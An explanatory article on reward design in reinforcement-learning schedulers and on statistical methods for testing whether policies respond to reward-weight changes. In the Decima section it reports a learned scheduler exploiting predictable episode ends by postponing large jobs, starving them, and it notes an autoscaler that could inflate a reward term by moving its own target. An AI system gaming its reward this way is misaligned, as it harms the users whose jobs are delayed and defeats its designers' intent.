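# Reward Weights in Reinforcement-Learning Schedulers: How Much They Change the Policy, and Why Reward Design Stays Hard

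## How a learned scheduler works and what its reward contains

Scheduling is deciding which task gets which resource, and when. Operating systems schedule processor time, factories schedule machines, and clinics schedule appointments. For most of the history of computing, engineers have written the rule by hand, such as first come first served or shortest job first, and then tuned it. A learned scheduler replaces that rule with a policy, a function that maps what the scheduler observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning produces it by trial and error, mostly in a simulator. Researchers have built such schedulers for computing clusters, autoscaling (adding and removing capacity as demand changes), radio networks, factories, electric-vehicle charging and spacecraft.

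The designer of a learned scheduler writes a reward rather than explicit rules, such as what to do with a long job when the queue is full. The reward is a number that the simulator computes as the schedule unfolds, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total. It is usually a weighted sum of terms that favor short waits and penalize energy use and missed deadlines. Whether changing the weights changes the schedule, as one would expect, is an empirical question, and testing it properly takes some experimental setup.

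### A cluster with a queue

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepRM, a scheduler for a small simulated cluster with two resources, which can be thought of as processors and memory. Jobs arrive at random, each with a known duration and a known demand for each resource, and run to the end once started. Four in five jobs are short, lasting 1 to 3 timesteps, and the others last 10 to 15.

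At each decision, the policy receives a state that describes how the jobs already placed occupy the two resources over the next 20 timesteps, what the first ten waiting jobs need, and how many more jobs are waiting behind them. Its action is either to pick one of those ten jobs to place or to stop placing jobs. Time advances only when the policy stops or picks a job that does not fit. The policy is a network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, and it outputs a probability for each of the eleven actions.

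At each timestep the simulator gives the scheduler a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value, while at γ = 1 it counts in full. Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process, a problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Job Scheduling and Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same framework for cloud scheduling generally.

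DeepRM's reward at each timestep is the sum of −1/T over all jobs in the system, waiting or running, where T is the job's duration. A job that needs 2 timesteps and leaves after 12 contributes −½ twelve times, or −6 in total. The 6 is the job's slowdown, which is the time it spent in the system divided by the time it needed. With γ = 1, the return equals minus the sum of all the slowdowns, so a policy that maximises the return minimises average slowdown.

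### How training turns reward into behaviour

Training starts with a network that picks actions more or less at random. For each sequence of arriving jobs, DeepRM's training loop runs 20 episodes, which diverge because the policy's choices are random. The algorithm averages the return at each timestep over the 20 episodes and subtracts that average from each episode's return. The difference is a rough estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the average return from a given timestep onward is −40, and the one episode in which the policy placed a short job at that timestep has a return of −34. The advantage is +6, so the update makes that action a little more probable in that state. A negative advantage would make it less probable. Policy gradient methods like this one multiply the gradient of each action's log-probability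 by its advantage and step in the resulting direction. Because only differences in return matter, a penalty that applies equally to every available action cancels out, however large its weight.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which commonly uses a second network in place of the simple average. This value network predicts the return from a given state, and the advantage is the return minus that prediction. PPO also reuses each batch of experience for several updates, which gets more learning from the same data but risks moving the policy far from the one that gathered it. To limit this risk, the algorithm tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and doesn't count further improvement once the ratio has moved past a limit, typically 0.8 or 1.2. On seven simulated robot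 tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO with this clipping averaged 0.82, while the same objective without it averaged −0.39. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls PPO one of the most popular algorithms that learn from fresh data gathered by the current policy. In scheduling, *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) lists PPO among the methods others have tried in chip factories, along with deep Q-networks, which learn a value for each action. *Graph-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Unrelated Parallel Machine Scheduling* (2026) uses PPO because it is stable and easy to implement.

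### The quantities that rewards measure

Most scheduling rewards draw on a few metrics, and an example with two jobs on one machine shows how they differ. Both jobs arrive at time zero, and one runs for 2 minutes and the other for 10. The machine draws 200 watts while it works, and its owner has promised to finish the short job within 5 minutes and the long one within 15. These promised limits are called service-level objectives (SLOs). A job's waiting time (start minus arrival) is w, and its running time is e.

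| Metric | Formula | Short job first | Long job first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean waiting time | average of w | 1 min | 5 min |
| Mean completion time | average of w + e | 7 min | 11 min |
| Mean slowdown | average of (w + e) / e | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Makespan | last finish − first arrival | 12 min | 12 min |
| Utilisation | machine time used / machine time available | 100% | 100% |
| Energy | sum of power × time | 40 Wh | 40 Wh |
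| SLO violations | number of jobs with w + e above the limit | 0 | 1 |

Four of the seven metrics favour running the short job first. The other three do not depend on the order, so no set of positive weights on these metrics could change which order is best. To change those three, the scheduler would have to do something wasteful, such as leaving the machine idle for 3 minutes between the jobs. That would raise the makespan to 15 minutes, lower utilisation to 80% and, at an idle draw of 100 watts, add 5 watt-hours of energy use.

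Slowdown treats a minute of waiting as worse for a short job than for a long one, which is often how users feel, but it becomes very large for very short jobs. A one-second job that waits 20 seconds has a slowdown of 21. *RLScheduler* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) therefore mostly uses bounded slowdown, max((w + e) / max(e, 10), 1), where w is the waiting time and e the run time, both in seconds. This gives 2.1 for the same job. Even so, the values vary widely. On one real record of supercomputer jobs, under a shortest-job-first rule, the average slowdown of a 256-job sequence was close to 1 most of the time but reached about 80,000 in short bursts. Utilisation varies much less. On another record, six quite different schedulers all had a utilisation between 0.637 and 0.642. Anyone who adds these two metrics together has to decide how to handle their different ranges.

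### The weighted sum, and four choices inside it

Designers rarely want only one of these things. The usual answer, as Gu and colleagues note, is a weighted combination:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each rᵢ is a reward term, meaning one measured quantity, and each wᵢ is its reward weight (not the waiting time w above). Quantities that should be kept small have a minus sign. With a weight of 1 on mean waiting minutes and 0.1 on watt-hours, the short-first order above gets a reward of −(1 + 4) = −5 and the long-first order gets −(5 + 4) = −9. Energy makes up most of the first total, but it doesn't affect which order scores higher because its term is the same for both.

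The reward configuration, the full specification used for training, has at least four parts, and changing any of them can alter what the policy learns. People who talk about "tuning the reward" tend to mean only one of these parts, the weights.

One design choice is which terms to include in the reward. Two schedulers from October 2026 both deal with deadlines, but their rewards have little in common. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) penalizes the number of missed hard deadlines, multiplied by a large coefficient, and rewards finishing tasks with soft deadlines early. It also penalizes the absolute difference between each client's share of deadlines met and that client's target, so a client at 99% with a target of 95% incurs the same penalty as one at 91%. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation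 Service* (2026), about language-model servers that adjust their power use to help steady the electricity grid, has separate penalties for a late first word and a late complete answer, plus a small bonus for each request that finishes in time. Both rewards encourage meeting deadlines, but they would rank some schedules differently.

Each term in the reward has a weight that sets how much it counts. *Learning to Remember* (2026) trains an autoscaler for small on-demand programs running near their users. Its reward adds four terms (SLO compliance, processor efficiency, success ratio and stability), and SLO compliance has a weight of 0.55 because latency is the main goal. *SCALE* (2026), which assigns the tasks of AI-agent workflows to servers, includes an energy term in its reward formula but sets its weight to 0, so the formula alone would give the wrong impression that the scheduler is energy-aware.

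The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its term. In the two-job example the idle gap added 5 watt-hours, which at a weight of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.5, the same as half a minute of mean waiting. If energy is recorded in kilowatt-hours and the weight stays the same, the penalty falls to 0.0005 and energy has almost no effect on the reward. *SCALE* guards against this by dividing communication cost and energy by reference maxima and by passing execution time through an exponential that keeps it between 0 and 1. However, exp(−t) falls by 0.63 between t = 0 and t = 1 and by less than 0.005 between t = 5 and t = 6, so an exponential like this makes the reward distinguish clearly between fast servers but barely between slow ones. Clipping and thresholds have a similar effect. In *Learning to Remember* the SLO term is at its maximum for any latency up to 20 milliseconds, declines linearly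 up to 50, and turns sharply negative beyond that, so reducing latency from 20 milliseconds to 10 does not increase the term. Its efficiency term peaks when processor use is at a target that the policy itself selects, so in principle the policy can increase this term by moving the target as well as by moving the load.

Finally, schedulers differ in when the reward arrives. DeepRM's simulator gives a penalty for every job at every timestep. RLScheduler's gives 0 for each decision until the whole job sequence has been scheduled, then gives the metric for the entire sequence as the reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does no harm because training uses only the accumulated reward. The delay doesn't change the total when γ = 1, but a single reward at the end makes it much harder for the algorithm to work out which of 256 decisions earned it. *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language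 Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026), on drone deliveries, combines the two approaches: it rewards completions and progress and penalizes missed deadlines in each time slot, then adds a final term at the end of the episode. In *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the true outcome depends on which patients turn up on the day of the appointment. The designers therefore give an estimated reward beforehand, based on each patient's predicted chance of not showing up, so the policy also trains on errors in that prediction.

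### Three systems and a promise

The early learned schedulers mostly had simple rewards, and their designers were optimistic about changing them. In the DeepRM paper, Mao and colleagues suggested replacing the slowdown reward with −1 per unfinished job per timestep to reduce completion time, the sum of the resources in use to raise utilisation, or −1 per timestep with any job unfinished to reduce makespan. They tested the first of these at 130% cluster load, meaning that jobs asked for 30% more than the cluster could supply. The policy trained on slowdown reached an average slowdown of 2.81 and an average completion time of 17.55, while the one trained on completion time reached 4.16 and 15.08. Each policy did better on its own metric than any other scheduler tested, but the slowdown policy had a longer average completion time than shortest-job-first, which reached 16.59. This is decent evidence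 that the policy followed its reward, though the change in reward was large. The two rewards differ only in the weight they give each job, which is 1/T for slowdown, where T is the job's duration, and 1 for completion time. Durations run from 1 to 15 timesteps, so the relative weight of two jobs can shift by up to a factor of fifteen. The paper gives one figure per reward and no spread over repeated training runs.

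*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) introduced Decima, a scheduler for clusters running the Spark data-processing system. Decima handles jobs made of many dependent stages, and the paper presents it as needing no human instruction "beyond a high-level objective". When that objective is average completion time, the reward after each action is minus the time elapsed times the number of jobs in the system. These penalties add up to the sum of the jobs' completion times, as the two-job example shows. Running the short job first leaves two jobs in the system for 2 minutes and one for 10, which makes 14, and the completion times of 2 and 12 also sum to 14. Running the long job first gives 22 by either calculation. For a continuous stream of jobs, the same link is Little's law, by which the average number of jobs present equals the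 arrival rate times the average time each one stays. On a 25-node cluster, Decima cut average completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules. When its designers changed the objective to makespan, the schedule changed visibly, with many jobs finishing together at the end of the batch.

When Decima's training episodes ended at a predictable time, the policy could avoid the penalty for certain large jobs by putting them off until then. In continuous operation, this starved those jobs indefinitely. Mao and colleagues fixed the problem by ending episodes at random times, without changing the reward formula.

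RLScheduler, built for batch jobs on supercomputers, came with the most explicit promise that changing the reward would produce a matching policy. Zhang and colleagues describe administrators who want high utilisation when a cluster is new and low waiting times later, and who must now retune their rules by hand. With RLScheduler, they would instead set a different metric as the reward and retrain (about 1.1 hours on one job record, on an ordinary processor). To make the policy fairer, they would replace the average slowdown over all jobs with the worst average slowdown of any single user.

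The retrained schedulers did well, often beating the fixed rules on the metric they had trained for. This supports the promise less than it seems to, because no table compares policies trained for different metrics on the same metric. The paper does compare learned policies with one another on bounded slowdown, but those policies differ in the job record they trained on. A policy can also do well on several goals without responding to any of them. On one of the synthetic workloads with backfilling (letting small jobs fill gaps) switched on, shortest-job-first, which has no reward, had the best bounded slowdown and waiting time of the six schedulers and tied for the best utilisation.

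All three groups also replaced one whole metric with another. A weighted sum is meant to allow finer control, so that moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 should shift the policy in the intended direction by a sensible amount. The remaining sections test whether it does, using published results that conflict.

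## How to test whether a policy responds to its reward weights

Part of the conflict comes from the term "sensitivity analysis", which researchers use for three different tests. In rescoring, they recalculate the reward for old policies' logged results using new weights. In a retraining sweep, they train new policies at each weight setting and compare the outcomes. The third test is for preference-conditioned policies, which receive the weights as an input. Researchers change the weights and check whether the same network behaves differently. They can describe results as "robust to the weights" after any of these tests, but only a retraining sweep shows what happens when a designer edits the reward and trains again.

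### Rescoring finished runs

*Learning to Remember*, the source of the edge autoscaler in the previous section, contains a typical rescoring test. Its reward weights are 0.55 for SLO compliance, 0.25 for processor efficiency, 0.12 for success ratio and 0.08 for stability. The designers raised and lowered each weight by 50% and recalculated every autoscaler's mean reward from existing runs. Their own autoscaler stayed first in all 12 settings. When they varied the four weights together, it also ranked first in all 81 combinations, with a lead of at least 0.067. Over the range they tried, its mean reward moved by 0.449 for the SLO compliance weight, 0.230 for processor efficiency, 0.120 for success ratio and 0.055 for stability.

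Those four numbers follow from arithmetic on the logs. The mean reward is w₁r̄₁ + w₂r̄₂ + w₃r̄₃ + w₄r̄₄, where r̄ᵢ is the average of term i over the finished run and is therefore fixed. Moving a weight from half its value to one and a half times its value changes the mean reward by wᵢr̄ᵢ, which is the term's original contribution. If the four numbers were calculated this way, they should add up to the mean reward, with a minus sign on stability because that term can only be a penalty. They give 0.449 + 0.230 + 0.120 − 0.055 = 0.744, and the autoscaler's reported mean reward was 0.750 on one test cluster and 0.714 on the other. The SLO weight looks the most influential mainly because it was already the largest.

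Rescoring shows whether the choice of a winner among finished systems depends on the weights, and here it doesn't. But it can't show what the autoscaler would have done if its designers had trained it with an SLO weight of 0.275, because the logs cover only the policy trained with the original weights. That policy kept its processor-use target at the lowest setting, 30%, most of the time, with every seed and on both clusters. A policy trained with less weight on latency might have packed the work more tightly, at 70%, or it might have settled on 30% again.

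### Running a retraining sweep

The first decision in a retraining sweep is what to measure. The reward is a poor choice because it contains the weights. In the two-job example, doubling the weight on waiting takes the reward for the short-first order from −5 to −6, even though the schedule is the same. Minutes of waiting, watt-hours and missed deadlines contain no weights, so they change only if the schedule does. It helps to log one such metric for each reward term. It also helps to log a measure of the actions, such as how often the autoscaler picked each target, because a policy's actions can change a lot while its averages barely move.

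The weights then need a range wide enough to change the reward substantially. If a term makes up 2% of the reward, doubling its weight raises its share to only about 4%, so it would not be surprising if the policy hardly changed. Weights spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, cover a much wider range than steps of 10% or 20%. The rest of the reward configuration and the amount of training should stay the same throughout, or the sweep will mix their effects with those of the weight.

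Each setting needs several training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, identical except for the seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, a t-test found a difference between the groups with p = 0.0016. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) got a similar result with another algorithm in *How Many Random Seeds?*, where two groups of five runs differed at p = 0.031. If someone had changed a reward weight between the two groups, they would have attributed the difference to the weight.

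The spread between seeds also varies between kinds of policy, so the tester has to measure it for the scheduler being tested. In *Learning to Remember*, the 95% interval for mean latency over ten runs was ±1.6 milliseconds for the proposed network and ±14.0 milliseconds for a simpler one, which ended up with different processor targets in different runs.

Every policy in the sweep should then be tested on the same job traces (recorded or simulated sequences of arriving jobs), and those traces should not appear in any policy's training data. If the test traces differ, a policy trained with a high weight on waiting time will look responsive to that weight just because it was tested on a quiet day. In the autoscaler experiments, the seed also selected the days of traffic, and the mean test load differed by a factor of 4.7 between seeds, so the designers only compared autoscalers that had the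 same seed.

The tester can then compare the change between weight settings with the spread between seeds at the same setting. A worked example of the statistics follows.

A sweep should also include two extreme weights, zero and one so large that the remaining terms hardly count, to check that the metric can move at all. If mean waiting time is the same at both extremes, the weights in between are unlikely to show a difference. Running hand-written rules on the same traces can help explain the lack of change. If shortest-job-first and longest-job-first differ by 20 minutes, scheduling order can affect waiting time, but changing the weight did not. The extremes also give a scale for smaller changes. If mean waiting time is 30 minutes at one extreme and 60 at the other, a shift of 2 minutes is about 7% of that range.

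### How many seeds a small change needs

Suppose a designer doubles the weight on waiting time and retrains, with five seeds at each setting. The mean wait falls from 41 minutes to 39, and the standard deviation between seeds is 4 minutes at both settings. The standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/5) ≈ 2.5 minutes, and with so few runs the 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors each way. The interval for the change of −2 minutes therefore runs from about −7.8 to +3.8, so these runs don't show whether doubling the weight shortened the wait, lengthened it or had no effect.

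A t-test on these numbers gives p ≈ 0.45, but this is only weak evidence that the policy was insensitive to the weight. If the true effect were exactly 2 minutes, five seeds per setting would produce a significant result only about 11% of the time.

The usual target is 80%, which statisticians call the power of the test. The number of seeds this takes at each setting is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

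where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the smallest change worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 4 and Δ = 2, the answer is about 63 seeds per setting, or 126 training runs for two settings. At the 1.1 hours that RLScheduler needed for one run, that is almost six days on a single processor. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning as a way of further training existing models, applies the same formula to its own run-to-run spread of 0.05. A gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per setting there, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Halving the change to be detected quadruples the number of seeds.

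Colas and colleagues compared two training methods using five seeds each. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but p was 0.1, and they calculated a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size. With ten seeds each, p fell to 0.0037. They also warn against estimating the standard deviation, σ, from a small pilot, because an estimate from five runs can easily be 40% too low. In their example, an error of that size would lead to planning 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot alone, which would be impractical for most scheduling studies.

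Widening the range of weights is usually the best way to gain statistical power with fewer training runs. If every doubling cuts the wait by 2 minutes, a sixteenfold increase cuts it by 8, and five or six seeds at each end are enough to detect that. The response may not continue at the same rate, but testing the extreme weights first will soon show whether it does.

Another option is to use the same seeds at every setting and compare runs within each seed. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), this multiplies the number of seeds needed by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results of runs that share a seed. At ρ = 0.5, the 63 seeds become about 32, and at ρ = 0 there is no reduction. Two runs that start from the same network may have little in common after thousands of updates under different rewards, so it would be unwise to assume a high correlation.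 A high correlation is more likely when the seed also selects the traffic, since a busy day raises latency for almost any policy.

Testing each trained policy more times also takes little compute, but it doesn't replace training more policies. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory on grid-world tasks, and separates randomness in testing from differences between training runs. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points took 43 seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three, because most of the spread in results came from real differences between the trained policies.

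A full sweep also involves many comparisons. Five weight settings and four metrics can produce 20 tests, and at the 5% level, one will be significant on average even if no weight has any effect. Colas and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which limits false positives but means each test needs still more seeds. A tester can reduce the number of tests by naming in advance the metric that each weight should change.

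### Showing that a weight has no effect

A non-significant result is not evidence that a weight has no effect. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading it that way one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. The error matters especially here because weak experiments tend to find that the policy doesn't respond to its weights, which is what some scheduling papers report.

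No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The tester first chooses a margin within which a change would not matter, say less than 3 minutes in either direction in the waiting-time example. The standard procedure then uses two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the weight cuts waiting time by 3 minutes or more, and the other of the hypothesis that it adds 3 minutes or more. If both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level, the effect is probably within the margin. As Tomek and colleagues explain, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

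With five seeds per setting, the 90% interval in the example runs from about −6.7 to +2.7 minutes. The interval contains zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends well past −3, so the result does not establish equivalence either. The experiment is inconclusive. If the designer had run 31 seeds per setting and found a change of −0.4 minutes with the same spread, the interval would run from −2.1 to +1.3, and it would be fair to conclude that doubling this weight has no effect worth caring about.

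If the weight has no effect, about 31 seeds per setting give an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 3 minutes in either direction. Lowering that margin to 2 minutes takes about 69 seeds, slightly more than the 63 needed to detect a 2-minute effect. Showing that a scheduler doesn't respond to a weight therefore takes at least as many seeds as showing that it does, and papers rarely report that many.

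The result depends on the equivalence margin, so the choice of margin needs a reason. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting it before the experiment. For a scheduler, the margin might be based on a delay that users would notice, or on a share of the difference in delay between the extreme weights. If the extreme weights give delays of 30 and 60 minutes, a margin of 3 minutes is a tenth of that difference.

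*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can also both succeed. With 250 seeds per setting and a change of −1 minute, the designer could say with some confidence that the weight has an effect, but a negligible one.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

Testing takes much less compute with a preference-conditioned policy. During training, the simulator usually draws new weights for every episode and gives them to the network along with the state, so the tester can later try 30 sets of weights on one trained network without retraining. If the behavior doesn't change, the network may have failed to learn to use the weights, even though separate policies trained at those weights would have behaved differently. Results from one network still reflect only one training run, so the tester still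 needs to train with several seeds.

The standard metrics for such policies can fail to detect that a policy does not respond to its weights at all. Consider three hypothetical schedulers, scored out of 10 for speed and for energy saving. Scheduler A scores 8 on both, whatever its weights. Scheduler B scores 10 for speed and 2 for energy saving when speed has the larger weight, and the reverse when energy saving does. Scheduler C has the same two behaviours but swapped, so it saves energy when the operator gives speed the larger weight.

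Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that a policy's results match or beat, measured from a reference point. From (0, 0), A covers 8 × 8 = 64. B and C each cover two rectangles of area 20 that overlap by 4, for a total of 36. Expected utility takes the best score in the policy's set of outcomes under each of many possible weights, then averages those scores. If all splits between speed and energy are equally likely, A, B and C all get 8. Hypervolume ranks A first even though it never responds to the weights, and neither metric separates B from C, although one follows the weights and the other does the opposite. Both metrics use only the set of outcomes, not which weights produced each one.

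de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, propose measuring that missing link. They define the controllability of an objective d as

COᵈ = E[fᵈ(w, v(w))]

where w is a set of weights drawn at random, v(w) is the vector of returns the policy gets when it receives those weights, and fᵈ measures how well the two match for objective d. The definition leaves f open. For weighted sums they use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the weights and the returns with their positions in order and then correlates the positions. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return on that objective, 0 means no consistent relation, and −1 means that the response runs backwards.

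For example, suppose a scheduler has mean waits of 41, 40, 42, 39 and 38 minutes at waiting-time weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ranked from worst to best, these waits are 2nd, 3rd, 1st, 4th and 5th. Their differences from the perfect order of 1 to 5 are 1, 1, −2, 0 and 0, and the squares of these differences sum to 6. Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × 24) = 0.7.

de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the idea on three games, each with three objectives, using 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. Their controllable policy used MOPPO, a version of PPO that keeps a separate value estimate for each objective and takes the weights as an input. They compared it with two policies that never see the weights. One was ordinary PPO. The other was MOPPO with the same varying weights in its training updates but not in the network's input, so it could only learn a compromise that suits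 the average weights. A usable metric ought at least to tell the first policy from the other two.

| Game | Hypervolume, PPO | Hypervolume, MOPPO without weight input | Hypervolume, MOPPO with weight input | Rank correlation for MOPPO with weight input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | avoiding death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | food −0.16, eating other snakes' remains −0.66, avoiding death 0.96 |
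| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | clearing lines 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotation 0.70 |

Ordinary PPO has the highest hypervolume in two of the three games, although weights can't steer it. Compared with the MOPPO policy that never sees the weights, the controllable one has a higher hypervolume in every game, but only slightly in the battle arena. Their expected utilities are even closer, at 1.65 against 1.69 in the battle arena and 5.71 against 5.82 in Tetris. The correlations between each weight and its reward are more informative. In Tetris, all three weights work as intended. In Snake, only the weight on avoiding death does, and raising the weight on eating remains reduces the reward the snakes get from it. The researchers suspect a flaw in the reward design.

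These correlations come from the best runs among 30 policies trained for each method and game, so they may be higher or lower than a typical run would give. The table gives no correlation for policies that never see the weights because their returns hardly vary, which makes the coefficient undefined or meaningless. That small variation is the evidence that these policies don't respond to the weights.

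*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure on simulated resource allocation, which is closer to scheduling. Its ordering score averages the rank correlation between weights and outcomes over all objectives and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. On a problem with 100 resources and 100 demands, the network with the best hypervolume (33.7 million, against 7.9 million for the simplest network) had the worst ordering score, 0.54 against 0.82. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means no correlation, so the network with the best hypervolume barely followed its weights.

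### The size of the response, and its side effects

Rank correlation, however, ignores the size of an effect. If each increase in the weight shortened the mean waiting time, but only from 41.00 minutes to 40.96 in total, the correlation would still be perfect. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also measure effect size in *One Policy, Many Styles*, a study of simulated humanoid robots. Their policy walks in a given direction while five weights control its style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raise one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 over 15 evaluations, split the remainder equally among the other four, and score every objective from 0 to 1.

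The results go into a table called the Preference-Reward Responsiveness matrix. The entry in row j and column k is the average slope of objective j as weight k rises. Diagonal entries show how much each weight moves its own objective, and the other entries show its side effects on other objectives. Selectivity is the average of the diagonal entries divided by the average size of the others, so a value above 1 means that, on average, weights move their own objectives more than they move the others.

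Because the 15 weights are evenly spaced, the average slope is the last score minus the first, divided by 0.9. An objective whose score rises and then falls back to its starting value therefore gets a slope of zero. The researchers also report rank accuracy, the share of all pairs of weights in which the higher weight produced the higher score. If the scores were random noise, rank accuracy would be about 0.5.

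Selectivity is uninformative for a scheduler with only two terms whose weights add up to 1. Raising one weight lowers the other by the same amount, so each objective responds equally strongly to both, and the ratio is 1 whenever both weights work in the right direction. With more terms, some of the side effects still come from the other weights shrinking. A retraining sweep can avoid this problem by raising one weight and keeping the others fixed, and it can fill in the same matrix with averages over seeds.

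Averages over the matrix can hide a weight that has almost no effect. One training method that Huang and colleagues tested computes a separate advantage for each objective and then combines them. In their main experiment, it had the best selectivity of four methods, 2.16, and an average diagonal entry of 0.232. But the entry for foot clearance was 0.575, while the one for smoothness was 0.009, with a rank accuracy of 0.53. Raising the smoothness weight from 0.05 to 0.95 improved smoothness by less than 1% of its scale. When the researchers added the terms together in the reward, as most schedulers do, the smoothness entry rose to 0.165, but the weight's average side effect on the other four objectives was larger, at 0.375.

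Huang and colleagues also compare their methods' hypervolumes with that of a policy that never responds to the weights. If such a policy scored 0.5 on all five objectives, its hypervolume would be 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. All four of their methods reached at least 0.10, so they conclude that all four respond to the weights. However, the comparison depends heavily on the 0.5. An unresponsive policy that scored 0.65 on every objective would have a hypervolume of 0.116, higher than three of the four methods achieved. The diagonal entries are better evidence, and for those three methods they show a clear response to the foot-clearance weight and almost none to the smoothness weight.

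## What published experiments found when the weights were changed

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 changed the reward weights of learned schedulers for a space probe, a 5G base station, a car park with electric-vehicle chargers and a group of data centres. Removing a reward term, or doubling every weight for one group of users, changed what the scheduler did. Smaller changes had uneven effects, and whether the policy seemed to respond to them often depended on the metric. None of the studies reports enough training runs per setting to distinguish a small response from variation between random seeds.

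### Changes of 10% to 25%

The most detailed results for small changes come from a simulated probe orbiting Saturn's moon Titan. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A physics-constrained deep reinforcement learning method for autonomous mission planning*, used PPO to train a planner that decides every minute whether to observe a surface target, send data to Earth or wait. Ordinary targets are worth 30 or 60 points, while short-lived ones start at 90 and lose value over time. The probe can store about 20 observations and has one eight-hour window a day for sending data. A mask gives zero probability to any action that would break a physical or safety limit, so the planner cannot choose such an action whatever the reward weights are.

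The reward has coefficients for observations, sending data, energy and storage use, and idling. Li and colleagues raised and lowered each one by 20%, moving the energy and storage coefficients together, and retrained the planner each time. This gave them nine policies, including the original. They trained each policy once, with the same seed, and tested it on the same 20 ten-day scenarios with 50 targets a day. They scored every policy with the original coefficients so that the scores would be comparable.

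| Coefficient changed | Daily reward, original coefficients | Targets completed | Downlink ratio | Average peak storage | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,324.5 | 60.7% | 0.821 | 86% | 246 Wh |
| Observation −20% | 1,289.8 | 59.0% | 0.836 | 81% | 269 Wh |
| Observation +20% | 1,336.2 | 61.7% | 0.803 | 92% | 224 Wh |
| Sending data −20% | 1,328.7 | 61.1% | 0.769 | 93% | 235 Wh |
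| Sending data +20% | 1,316.8 | 59.8% | 0.861 | 77% | 244 Wh |
| Energy and storage −20% | 1,331.4 | 61.3% | 0.814 | 93% | 210 Wh |
| Energy and storage +20% | 1,297.6 | 59.5% | 0.829 | 80% | 304 Wh |
| Idling −20% | 1,322.9 | 60.6% | 0.820 | 87% | 247 Wh |
| Idling +20% | 1,321.7 | 60.8% | 0.817 | 86% | 240 Wh |

Changing the weights had little effect on the planner's reward score, which ranged from 2.6% below the original to 0.9% above it. Larger differences are certainly possible, since the planner beat its closest learned rival by 13% to 19% on the same metric in ten-day tests. Completion rates differed by less than one and a half targets a day.

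The weights had a clear effect on the probe's energy and storage. The probe has to keep 200 watt-hours in reserve. Its lowest energy level was 46 watt-hours above that reserve with the original coefficients, 10 above it with lighter resource penalties and 104 above it with heavier ones. The observing instruments draw 500 watts, so 10 watt-hours would run them for a little over a minute. At its average daily peak in storage use, the probe had room for four or five more observations with the higher coefficient for sending data, and for one with the lower coefficient. These differences would matter to a mission operator, although they barely change the reward.

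The reward is a weak indicator of policy change here because the original policy was trained to maximise it, and modest departures from a near-optimal policy usually lower the reward only slightly. Three of the retrained policies scored higher than the original on the original objective, so the original policy fell at least 0.9% short of the best achievable reward on these scenarios. Most of the differences in the reward column are no larger than that.

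Li and colleagues measured the spread between seeds only under different conditions, with 30 targets a day over 100 days, where five training runs had a standard deviation of 0.8% of the reward. If the spread was similar in the coefficient tests, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.2%. The 2.6% drop would then be a little over two standard deviations, and the other seven changes are smaller. Reliably detecting a 0.9% change would take about 14 seeds per setting, according to the formula in the previous section.

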